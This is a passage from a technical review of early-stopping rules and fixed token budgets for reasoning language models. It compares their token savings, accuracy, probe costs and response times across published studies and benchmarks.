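Nguyen and colleagues used this method to test ten rules on the same traces. At each checkpoint the model generates one probe long enough for the rule that needs the most text, and the other rules use only the part they need. Sharing the traces saves a great deal of computing and removes a source of noise, because no rule can look better by getting easier traces. The method works only for rules that leave the text before the stopping point unchanged. Nobody can replay Settle on the original model's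 traces, for example, because training changes what the model writes.

A live service samples a new trace for every request. When Dong and colleagues ran LearnStop in a live vLLM engine with Qwen3-8B, only 53% to 58% of requests stopped at the checkpoint that replay had predicted. The averages were much closer to the predictions, with the share of questions stopped early within 5 percentage points and token use as a fraction of full reasoning within 0.06. Replay is therefore a reasonable guide to a policy's average token use but a poor guide to where it will stop on a particular request.

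A replay can also overstate savings when the checks run outside the reasoning model. It ends the trace the moment the rule triggers, but in a live service the reasoning model may keep writing while another model reads its trace, and the provider may bill for those extra tokens. Wang and colleagues note that their estimates do not include the overhead of these checks or show that cancelling a request saves the full amount.

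### Natural and forced accuracy

A policy's accuracy depends on how researchers grade responses that reach the token limit before the model finishes reasoning. Brown and colleagues report both natural accuracy, which counts these responses as wrong, and forced accuracy, for which they prompt the model for a short final answer and grade that instead. Responses that finish on their own count the same way in both.

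Natural and forced accuracy can move in opposite directions. With a 16,384-token limit on MATH-500, Settle with w = 0.10 raised Qwen3-4B's natural accuracy from 93.9% to 94.4% but lowered its forced accuracy from 95.2% to 94.7%. The trained model finishes more often within the limit, which helps only if unfinished responses count as wrong. Forced accuracy is the better basis for comparing an adaptive rule with a fixed budget, because natural accuracy counts every trace the budget cuts off as wrong.

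For traces that finish, researchers also have to choose between the model's own reply and a short probe at the end of the trace. Dong and colleagues use the probe for their main results so that early and late answers have the same format. The choice matters most for models that work out the solution in the reply. For R1-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, the fixed budget saved 16.5% of tokens and LearnStop 8.2% when full reasoning meant the trace plus a probe. When the model's own reply replaced the probe, the fixed budget saved 9.4% and LearnStop 19.6%. Part of the change comes from the reply making the full-reasoning baseline longer, since a policy that stops early with a short answer also saves the reply's tokens.

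### TITE

A rule often improves either accuracy or token use while worsening the other. Nguyen and colleagues combine the two in a score called TITE (Target-Integrated Token Efficiency), which compares a method with their hindsight oracle. The oracle knows the right answer to each question.

The calculation starts with a series of accuracy targets between the model's accuracy without thinking, a₀, and the oracle's accuracy, a_H:

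a(q) = a₀ + q × (a_H − a₀), for 1,000 values of q from 0.001 to 1.

For each target, C(q) is the smallest token count c such that the questions the method answers correctly with at most c tokens each make up a share a(q) of all questions. The score is then

TITE = average over q of min(1, C_oracle(q) / C_method(q)),

and a target that the method never reaches counts as zero. A method that matches the oracle at every target scores 1.

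In the invented example, the model gets nothing right without thinking, and the oracle stops each trace where its answer settles. Full reasoning needs 600 tokens to reach the first third of the targets, 1,200 to reach the second and 4,000 to reach the last, while the oracle needs 200, 400 and 3,000. The ratios of oracle tokens to full-reasoning tokens are 0.33, 0.33 and 0.75, so full reasoning scores their average, 0.47. The 3,000-token budget scores 0.56. The 1,800-token budget scores 0.22 because it never reaches the last third of the targets.

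TITE does not count tokens spent on wrong answers, because C(q) depends only on the questions that the method gets right. If the example had a fourth question that no policy could solve, a rule that stopped working on it after 200 tokens would score the same as one that spent 30,000. On hard benchmarks, unfinished traces can use most of the tokens, and TITE leaves those tokens out.

A method can also score high while losing a lot of accuracy. On the maths and science benchmarks with gpt-oss-20b, DEER scored 0.381 with an accuracy of 77.3%. Statistical Early Exit, a rule based on how often expressions of uncertainty appear in the trace, scored only 0.191, although its accuracy was 82.4%, the same as full reasoning. It kept that accuracy by saving few tokens, and an operator cannot tell from the score whether DEER's saving is worth losing five points of accuracy.

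A method can have a positive average TITE score even if its average accuracy is lower than without thinking. If it does worse than no thinking on one benchmark, it scores zero there, not a negative number, so good results on other benchmarks can keep the average positive. On the two factuality benchmarks, Thought Calibration had the highest TITE score for Qwen3.5-4B, 0.044, but its average accuracy was 49.2%, compared with 52.4% without thinking.

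Nguyen and colleagues do not list TITE scores for fixed budgets alongside those of the ten rules, so readers can see how far each rule is from the oracle but not whether a fixed budget would have come closer. Lucky answers also inflate the oracle's performance, so even a very good rule would probably score well below 1.

### Reasoning that continues after a forced stop

A count of thinking tokens misses any reasoning that a model continues in its visible reply after a forced stop. Nguyen and colleagues checked for such reasoning by searching the replies for new thinking markers and for words such as "wait", "hmm" and "actually".

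With Qwen3.5-4B, nearly half of the replies after early stops contained signs of continued reasoning, and the rate stayed substantial at later stopping points. For Gemma 4 E4B, the rate fell from about 20% to almost zero. Replies from gpt-oss-20b showed almost no such signs at any stopping point. The word search is crude because a model can use "actually" in an ordinary explanation or continue a calculation without using any of the searched words.

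The extra work can make a budget look better than it is. Suppose that, in the invented example, the 1,800-token budget cuts off the model's reasoning on the third question, and the model uses another 1,200 tokens in its reply to reach the answer. It now gets all three questions right. A researcher who counted only thinking tokens would report 3,600 tokens, the same as ideal stopping. The actual total is 4,800, the same as for a budget of 3,000.

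An adaptive rule benefits in the same way when it stops too early and the model finishes reasoning in the reply, as happened with OS-Pruner on the AIME. Researchers can avoid this by counting every output token, as Nguyen and colleagues do, or by limiting the forced answer to a few tokens. The limit has to apply to both policies, or part of the difference in accuracy will come from reply length.

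## Adaptive stopping against fixed budgets at matched compute

Under the same error limit, adaptive stopping saves more tokens than a fixed budget on some tasks and fewer on others. In the broadest test of a trained stopping rule, the rule's token savings were about two percentage points higher than a fixed budget's on average, but the difference ranged from 17 points higher to 14 points lower on individual tasks.

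### A trained rule under a 5% limit

Dong and colleagues compared LearnStop, their classifier on provisional answers, with fixed budgets in 15 combinations of four models and five benchmarks, including AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths word problems. For each combination, they split the questions into random halves 50 times. They used one half to certify both kinds of policy at a limit of 5% lost questions and pick the policy of each kind that used the least compute, then measured the savings on the other half.

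The table gives the average share of full reasoning's tokens saved, with the fixed budget first in each cell and LearnStop second.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | R1-Qwen-7B | R1-Llama-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 34.1%, 45.7% | 33.6%, 50.6% | 16.5%, 8.2% | 1.3%, 0.0% |
| MATH-500 | 13.7%, 25.2% | 18.3%, 28.7% | 22.9%, 18.8% | 21.2%, 14.9% |
| AQuA | 18.7%, 29.1% | not run | not run | not run |
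| MMLU-Pro | 31.1%, 26.0% | 33.4%, 19.2% | 24.2%, 19.8% | 30.2%, 23.9% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 4.0%, 11.0% | 4.7%, 19.2% | not run | not run |

LearnStop saved more in seven combinations and the fixed budget in eight. On GSM8K and MATH-500 with the two Qwen3 models, LearnStop saved 10.4 to 17.0 points more than the fixed budget. Its accuracy there was 2.4 to 2.9 points below full reasoning but within 0.3 points of the fixed budget's, so the extra saving sacrificed almost no accuracy compared with the fixed budget. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget saved 4.4 to 14.3 points more than LearnStop with all four models.

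The maths result is firmer than the MMLU-Pro result. LearnStop led in at least 98% of the splits in all four Qwen3 maths combinations, while on MMLU-Pro it trailed as consistently only with Qwen3-32B and R1-Llama-8B. Dong and colleagues also generated the traces for two combinations three times. LearnStop's lead on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B stayed between 15.7 and 19.4 points. On MMLU-Pro with Qwen3-8B, LearnStop ranged from 5.2 points behind to 3.4 points ahead, so a gap of a few points can come from the sampled traces alone.

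The GPQA-Diamond results favour LearnStop, but each split has 99 test questions. Most of LearnStop's lead with Qwen3-32B disappears when both policies lose the same share of questions.

### Rules that use a single signal

Dong and colleagues also tested simpler rules that each use one signal: the model's confidence in its provisional answer, the entropy of that answer, a sudden jump in confidence, or the number of consecutive checkpoints with the same answer. The four rules certified together as one policy saved less than the fixed budget in 13 of the 15 combinations, and the answer-agreement rule alone saved less in 14.

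Each signal is sometimes strong for a wrong answer that the model would later correct. Only a very cautious threshold therefore passes the test under a 5% limit, and such a threshold stops few traces early. A fixed budget shortens every long trace regardless of the signal. The probes added only 0.8% to 7.2% to the reasoning tokens, so their overhead was not the reason.

These rules use the same signals as DEER, EAT and similar systems but not their checkpoints or prompts. Nguyen and colleagues ran versions closer to the published systems on five models and eight benchmarks, mostly with one setting per rule for all tasks. The table gives accuracy and TITE, the score from 0 to 1 that compares a rule with their hindsight oracle, averaged over five maths and science benchmarks. Three of the rules are new here. EntroCut stops when the tokens of a trial answer have low entropy, CoDE-Stop extends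 DEER by tracking changes in confidence, and DTSR-1 has the model score whether its reasoning is sufficient.

| Method | gpt-oss-20b | Qwen3.5-9B | R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 82.4% | 82.1% | 76.6% |
| No thinking | 38.1% | 51.3% | 26.9% |
| Statistical Early Exit | 82.4%, 0.191 | 84.1%, 0.176 | 76.6%, 0.196 |
| PUMA | 79.9%, 0.278 | 78.4%, 0.165 | 73.8%, 0.293 |
| DEER | 77.3%, 0.381 | 74.0%, 0.193 | 72.7%, 0.362 |
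| EntroCut | 77.3%, 0.380 | 74.1%, 0.207 | 71.4%, 0.382 |
| Ten equal answers | 74.1%, 0.289 | 72.1%, 0.163 | 72.1%, 0.247 |
| Dynasor | 70.9%, 0.286 | 59.9%, 0.094 | 62.8%, 0.294 |
| DTSR-1 | 70.4%, 0.281 | 53.9%, 0.052 | 52.3%, 0.282 |
| Thought Calibration | 66.1%, 0.216 | 51.9%, 0.042 | 55.3%, 0.189 |
| CoDE-Stop | 60.1%, 0.254 | 59.0%, 0.087 | 50.8%, 0.300 |
| TERMINATOR | 45.0%, 0.089 | 63.3%, 0.077 | 28.6%, 0.017 |

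DEER and EntroCut scored well on TITE but lost about 4 to 8 points of accuracy. TERMINATOR did far worse than its own paper reported, and on R1-Qwen3-8B it was barely more accurate than no thinking. Nguyen and colleagues retrained TERMINATOR and Thought Calibration on their own set of maths problems, so their results may understate how well the two methods perform with their original training data.

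The best rule also changes with the subject. The next table shows the method with the highest TITE in each setting and its change in accuracy from full reasoning. Exit agreement combines the other rules and stops when enough of them would stop. Nguyen and colleagues chose its settings by their average TITE on the benchmarks, which probably inflates its results.

| Model | Maths and science | Programming | Factual accuracy |
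|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E4B | Exit agreement, −14.6 | Thought Calibration, −2.8 | Exit agreement, +0.2 |
| gpt-oss-20b | DEER, −5.1 | DTSR-1, −4.6 | Thought Calibration, −0.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Exit agreement, −10.5 | Thought Calibration and exit agreement, −10 | Thought Calibration, −7.7 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | EntroCut, −8.0 | Statistical Early Exit, +0.5 | Statistical Early Exit and exit agreement, 0.0 and −5.0 |
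| R1-Qwen3-8B | EntroCut, −5.2 | CoDE-Stop, −15.6 | CoDE-Stop, +1.0 |

Six of the ten rules, as well as the combination, rank first in at least one case. Scores on programming and factual questions were low in almost all cases. The best TITE for Qwen3.5-9B on factual questions was 0.006.

The no-thinking baseline amounts to a fixed budget of zero, so it allows one direct comparison with the stopping rules. On the factual benchmarks, seven of the ten rules were less accurate than this baseline with Qwen3.5-4B, and seven were less accurate with Qwen3.5-9B.

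Even when an early answer is correct, the reasoning may justify it less well. Nguyen and colleagues had another model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, grade how well the shortened reasoning supported the answer. For correct answers from four stopping rules, the grade was lower than with full reasoning in 63 of 64 comparisons. This matters if users read the reasoning. A fixed budget also cuts off part of the reasoning, but they did not grade that case.

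### Tuned caps for newer models

Wang and colleagues compared adaptive rules with a tuned cap, a fixed budget whose length they chose separately for each of 35 model-benchmark pairs. Whenever a cap or a rule cut off a trace, the decision model Jev picked the answer, so the test compares when to stop rather than how to choose the answer.

Their rules call Jev every 500 tokens up to 16,000. One rule stops when Jev's confidence in its preferred option is high enough and that option hasn't changed since the previous check. Another uses two other Jev scores, one for whether the reasoning has settled on an answer and one for whether more reasoning would be useful. A third stops when either of the first two would, and the last policy picks one of the three for each pair. They tuned every policy to lose at most one point of accuracy on the training questions, and the table shows the averages on held-out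 questions.

| Policy | Cost saved | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned cap | 63.3% | −0.13 points |
| Confident and unchanged | 68.8% | −0.42 points |
| Settled, little use in continuing | 68.7% | −0.61 points |
| Either condition | 70.8% | −0.62 points |
| Rule chosen for each pair | 71.3% | −0.58 points |

A plain cap delivers most of the saving. The best adaptive policy saves 8.0 percentage points more but loses more accuracy. When Wang and colleagues allowed an accuracy loss of two points on the training questions, the tuned cap saved 68.7% and lost 0.83 points on held-out questions. Linear interpolation suggests that a cap losing 0.58 points, as the adaptive policy does, would save about 67%. At equal accuracy, the adaptive policy's lead is probably closer to 4 or 5 points than 8.

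The average again hides large differences between benchmarks. Each cell below gives the cost saved and the accuracy.

| Benchmark | Full reasoning | Tuned cap | Best adaptive policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA-Diamond | 88.3% | 38.6%, 87.5% | 59.6%, 85.7% |
| SuperGPQA | 66.3% | 64.4%, 65.4% | 77.0%, 65.3% |
| MedQA | 95.1% | 57.4%, 94.8% | 60.8%, 94.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 48.9% | 76.5%, 49.3% | 79.6%, 48.9% |
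| MMLU-Pro | 86.1% | 79.6%, 87.1% | 79.6%, 87.1% |

Adaptive stopping had its clearest advantage on SuperGPQA, where its token savings were 12.6 points higher than the fixed budget's, with almost the same accuracy. On MMLU-Pro, the tuning chose a 500-token cap every time. The adaptive policy's first check also comes at 500 tokens, so it could not stop earlier and the two policies were identical.

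On GPQA-Diamond, the adaptive policy saved 21 points more than the tuned cap but lost 2.59 points of accuracy, compared with 0.83 for the cap. When Wang and colleagues switched off the stopping rule but kept the budgets chosen for the adaptive policy, the loss fell to 1.35 points. The stopping rule therefore accounts for 1.24 points of the 1.76-point difference, and the shorter budgets account for the other 0.52. The 95% interval for the adaptive policy's loss runs from 0.7 to 4.5 points, so its long-run loss may or may not exceed its one-point target, but it was clearly the riskier choice.

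The tuned cap may also have been at a disadvantage because Wang and colleagues chose it from ten lengths, with none between 16,000 and 32,000 tokens. A finer grid helped Dong and colleagues' fixed budgets and might narrow the gap between the cap and adaptive stopping here too, especially on GPQA-Diamond, where the chosen caps were longest.

### How far apart answers settle

Some traces on GPQA-Diamond reach their answers late, so a fixed budget has to be long for every question. This is why Dong and colleagues could save only 4% to 5% with a fixed budget. A rule that detects early answers can stop those traces and let the slower ones run.

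The caps that Wang and colleagues tuned show the same problem. On MMLU-Pro, 500 tokens was enough for all seven models. On GPQA-Diamond, the most common cap ranged from 4,000 tokens for gpt-oss-120b to 32,000 for MiniMax M3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. Half of DeepSeek V4 Pro's traces on this benchmark are shorter than 852 tokens, yet its usual cap was 16,000. The adaptive policy's advantage was largest with MiniMax M3, where it saved 39 points more than the cap.

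The spread in how many tokens questions need matters on easy maths too. For Qwen3-32B on GSM8K, a budget large enough to keep nearly all the slower answers gives half of the questions at least twice the tokens they need. LearnStop had its largest lead here, 17 points.

In *Predictive Scheduling*, Brown and colleagues used the same spread in token needs by predicting each question's needs in advance, without monitoring the reasoning. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy by up to 7.9 points over equal budgets with the same total number of tokens, more than half of the gain possible with perfect predictions. To train the predictor, they generated 100 traces for each question and forced an answer every 16 tokens, up to 256.

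Those budgets are very tight, which probably explains the large gain. With an average of 64 tokens per question, nearly every trace is cut short, so moving tokens from a hopeless question to a promising one immediately improves accuracy. The advantage disappeared at 128 tokens per question, so a service that gives its model thousands probably won't see the same benefit.

### Detecting that an answer has settled

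On MMLU-Pro, a fixed budget does better than adaptive stopping for the Qwen3 models, even though their answers settle at widely different points. That spread helps adaptive stopping only if the stopping rule can detect which answers have settled.

On MMLU-Pro, a version of LearnStop's classifier that used only reasoning length saved at least as much as the full version for three of the four models. The confidence features, which help in maths, reduced the saving here. A classifier that relies on length alone is close to a fixed budget, except that its probes use extra compute.

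On the Qwen3 maths combinations, the signals complement one another. The best single group of features saved 22.2% on average, less than the fixed budget's 24.9%, but all eight features together saved about 37.6%. EAT and Settle also beat fixed budgets in their own papers, mostly on maths.

Nguyen and colleagues closely examined two models, gpt-oss-20b and Qwen3.5-4B, and found that most stopping rules failed most often by stopping before the model had a reliable answer. This failure was especially common for TERMINATOR, Thought Calibration, Dynasor and CoDE-Stop. In far fewer traces, the model moved past a correct answer and never returned to it.

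### Questions the model gets wrong anyway

A fixed budget shortens every long trace, including those that would have ended in a wrong answer, and cutting those does not reduce accuracy. An adaptive rule may let them continue, because its stopping condition is not met while the model keeps changing its answer.

The table shows how much this contributed in Dong and colleagues' MMLU-Pro results. The savings are percentage points of the tokens that full reasoning uses across all questions.

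| Model | Questions wrong after full reasoning | Saved on them, fixed budget | Saved on them, LearnStop | Fixed budget's lead on all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 24% | 12.3 | 8.2 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18% | 13.6 | 8.0 | 14.3 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 41% | 15.1 | 11.9 | 4.4 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 40% | 19.8 | 16.2 | 6.3 |

For three models, more than half of the fixed budget's lead comes from questions the model gets wrong anyway. For Qwen3-32B, the share is about 40%. On GSM8K and MATH-500, the Qwen3 models get only 3% to 8% of questions wrong, so there are few such questions to save tokens on.

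LearnStop beats the fixed budget on GPQA-Diamond even though the Qwen3 models get 37% to 38% of the questions wrong, so the share of wrong answers does not alone decide which method wins. Late correct answers force the fixed budget to be so long that it also rarely cuts traces that would never reach a correct answer. With Qwen3-32B, the fixed budget saved only 3.0 points on the questions the model gets wrong, while LearnStop saved 10.8.

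Subject matter is also a poor guide. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison on only the maths, physics, chemistry and engineering questions in MMLU-Pro. The fixed budget still saved more for three of the four models, so operators cannot assume that a trained rule will do better because their questions are mathematical.

### Looser error limits

An operator who accepts more lost answers may need a different kind of policy. In eight of the 15 combinations, the policy that saved more changed at least once as Dong and colleagues raised the limit on lost answers from 5% to 20%. The table gives LearnStop's lead over the fixed budget in percentage points, with negative numbers where the fixed budget saved more.

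| Benchmark and model | 5% limit | 10% limit | 15% limit | 20% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | +17.0 | +18.3 | +20.5 | +13.2 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | +11.5 | +13.8 | +9.5 | +7.5 |
| AQuA, Qwen3-8B | +10.4 | 0.0 | −2.7 | −0.9 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | +7.0 | +3.7 | −6.9 | −7.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | +14.6 | +9.5 | +1.6 | −3.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | −14.3 | −3.9 | −4.4 | +2.0 |

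On GPQA-Diamond, a looser limit allows a shorter fixed budget that misses answers the model reaches late. With Qwen3-32B, the fixed budget's saving rises from 4.7% at the 5% limit to 55.0% at the 20% limit, while LearnStop's rises from 19.2% to 51.4%. But accuracy falls considerably, with LearnStop already lowering it from 63.0% to 56.3% at the 15% limit.

Loosening the limit can also favour the trained rule. With R1-Qwen-7B on GSM8K, the fixed budget saves 16.5% at the 5% limit and never more than 17.7% at looser ones. The traces average only 189 tokens and the candidate budgets are 128 tokens apart, so there is probably no shorter useful budget to choose. LearnStop's saving rises from 8.2% to 28.6% as the limit loosens.

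### The price of probes

LearnStop's lead also depends on what a provider charges for re-sent text. The break-even price is the price of a re-sent token, as a fraction of the price of a generated token, at which the lead disappears. Dong and colleagues calculated it for several probing schedules. For the last column, they used the calibration questions to choose among four schedules.

| Benchmark and model | 14 checkpoints | 4 checkpoints | 2 checkpoints | Schedule chosen by calibration |
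|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen3-8B | 0.043 | – | 0.77 | 0.30 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | 0.079 | 0.34 | – | 0.29 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-8B | 0.027 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| MATH-500, Qwen3-32B | 0.026 | 0.059 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-8B | 0.014 | 0.053 | 0.039 | 0.027 |
| GPQA-Diamond, Qwen3-32B | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.22 | 0.099 |

A dash means that the fixed budget saved more even when re-sent text was free. With a discounted prefix cache, re-sent text has a price of about 0.025, and probing at all 14 checkpoints is barely worthwhile on MATH-500, clearly worthwhile on GSM8K, and not worthwhile on GPQA-Diamond with Qwen3-8B. Without a cache, the price is about 0.25, and probing is not worthwhile in any of these settings. In many cases, every certified LearnStop threshold then costs more than full reasoning, so the policy falls back to letting the model finish.

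Probing less often reduces overhead but also gives fewer chances to stop early. With two checkpoints instead of 14, LearnStop's saving on GSM8K with Qwen3-32B falls from 50.6% to 23.7% if re-sent text is not counted.

A rule that reads hidden states avoids most of this overhead because it needs a probe only when it stops. At a price of 0.25, Dong and colleagues' HiddenStop saved 9.5% on MATH-500 with Qwen3-8B, while the fixed budget saved 7.1% and LearnStop saved nothing. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget still saved more than HiddenStop, 22.5% against 14.7%.

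Checks by an outside model also cost money. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and each check in Wang and colleagues' test reads about 1,000 tokens of reasoning. One check therefore costs as much as about 11 output tokens from DeepSeek V4 Pro, or 150 from the much cheaper DeepSeek V4 Flash. With a check every 500 tokens, monitoring V4 Flash adds roughly 30% to the cost of its reasoning. This probably helps explain why, on all five benchmarks, the tuning most often chose a plain cap for V4 Flash. The rule based on Jev's confidence cost significantly more than the tuned cap in nine of the 35 pairs.

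### Response times

On an operator's own server, generating fewer tokens saves time. Dong and colleagues served Qwen3-8B to 16 simultaneous requests and timed 167 questions per benchmark. On MATH-500, LearnStop took 80% of the average time of full reasoning, and the fixed budget took 93%. On MMLU-Pro, the fixed budget was faster, taking 60% compared with 65% for LearnStop.

Averages hide which users benefit. The table gives the median response time and the time that the slowest tenth of requests exceeded.

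| Policy | MATH-500, median | MATH-500, slowest tenth | MMLU-Pro, median | MMLU-Pro, slowest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full reasoning | 40 s | 119 s | 31 s | 139 s |
| Fixed budget | 41 s | 117 s | 32 s | 48 s |
| LearnStop, 14 checkpoints | 31 s | 86 s | 21 s | 63 s |

The fixed budget did not shorten typical requests, because most traces ended before reaching it, but it cut the time for the slowest requests on MMLU-Pro from 139 seconds to 48. LearnStop shortened typical requests by about a quarter to a third. An operator who has promised a maximum wait may therefore prefer a fixed budget even on a task where a trained rule saves more tokens.

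### Choosing with calibration questions

Operators can use the same calibration questions to certify both adaptive stopping and fixed budgets, so they don't have to guess which will suit a task. Dong and colleagues found that deploying whichever certified policy used the least compute saved 23.7% on average, one percentage point more than always using LearnStop and three more than always using a fixed budget.

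The main benefit of using calibration questions to choose between a fixed budget and LearnStop is avoiding large losses. Compared with the better policy for each task, always using a fixed budget loses up to 17.0 points, and always using LearnStop loses up to 14.3, or 27.4 with a discounted prefix cache. Choosing by calibration kept the loss to 5.2 points or less at all three prices, except on GPQA-Diamond, where it reached 11.6 points because there were only 99 calibration questions.

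With Qwen3-32B on questions like those in GSM8K, choosing among fixed budgets and four probing schedules saved 49.3% of tokens, or about 460 million per million requests. The best fixed budget saved 33.6%, or about 315 million. On questions like those in MMLU-Pro, choosing among the same options saved 31.2%, compared with 33.4% for the best fixed budget and 19.2% for LearnStop with all 14 checkpoints.

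Dong and colleagues combined the two approaches by adding a maximum length to LearnStop. On average, the combination saved 5.5 points less than the better of the two separate policies. It had only five lengths to choose from, and testing six families of policies made certification stricter for each one. The combination may still work with more calibration data.

LearnStop's lead also depends on how many labelled questions it trains on. With only 50, it kept at least three quarters of its lead in two of the seven combinations where it was ahead, but less than half in four. Where the fixed budget was ahead, it stayed ahead when LearnStop trained on fewer questions.

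### Alternatives to stopping early

Retraining the model can save more tokens than either approach. AdaptThink-7B is a version of R1-Qwen-7B trained with reinforcement learning to skip reasoning on easy questions. Dong and colleagues compared it with policies certified at the 5% limit on the original model, this time including the visible reply in the token count.

| Benchmark | AdaptThink, tokens saved | AdaptThink, questions lost | Fixed budget, tokens saved | LearnStop, tokens saved |
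|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 36.4% | 4.5% | 9.4% | 19.6% |
| MATH-500 | 56.3% | 3.4% | 24.9% | 22.8% |
| MMLU-Pro | 19.6% | 9.5% | 28.5% | 19.3% |

On the two maths benchmarks, the retrained model saved far more tokens than the fixed budget and was slightly more accurate than the original model. On MMLU-Pro, it saved fewer tokens than the fixed budget and lost almost twice as many questions as the limit allows. It has no setting that would reduce the loss to a chosen level.

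Switching to a different model may also cost less. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-6 Luna at low reasoning effort, without any cap or stopping rule, on four of their benchmarks. It cost less than each of the seven reasoning models when those models stopped at 1,500 tokens and Jev answered, and it was at least as accurate in 18 of the 28 comparisons. On GPQA-Diamond, Luna cost $0.31 per 1,000 questions, compared with $0.34 to $4.27 for the seven models. Wang and colleagues did not compare Luna with the tuned caps or the adaptive rules, which cost less than the 1,500-token budget on most benchmarks.
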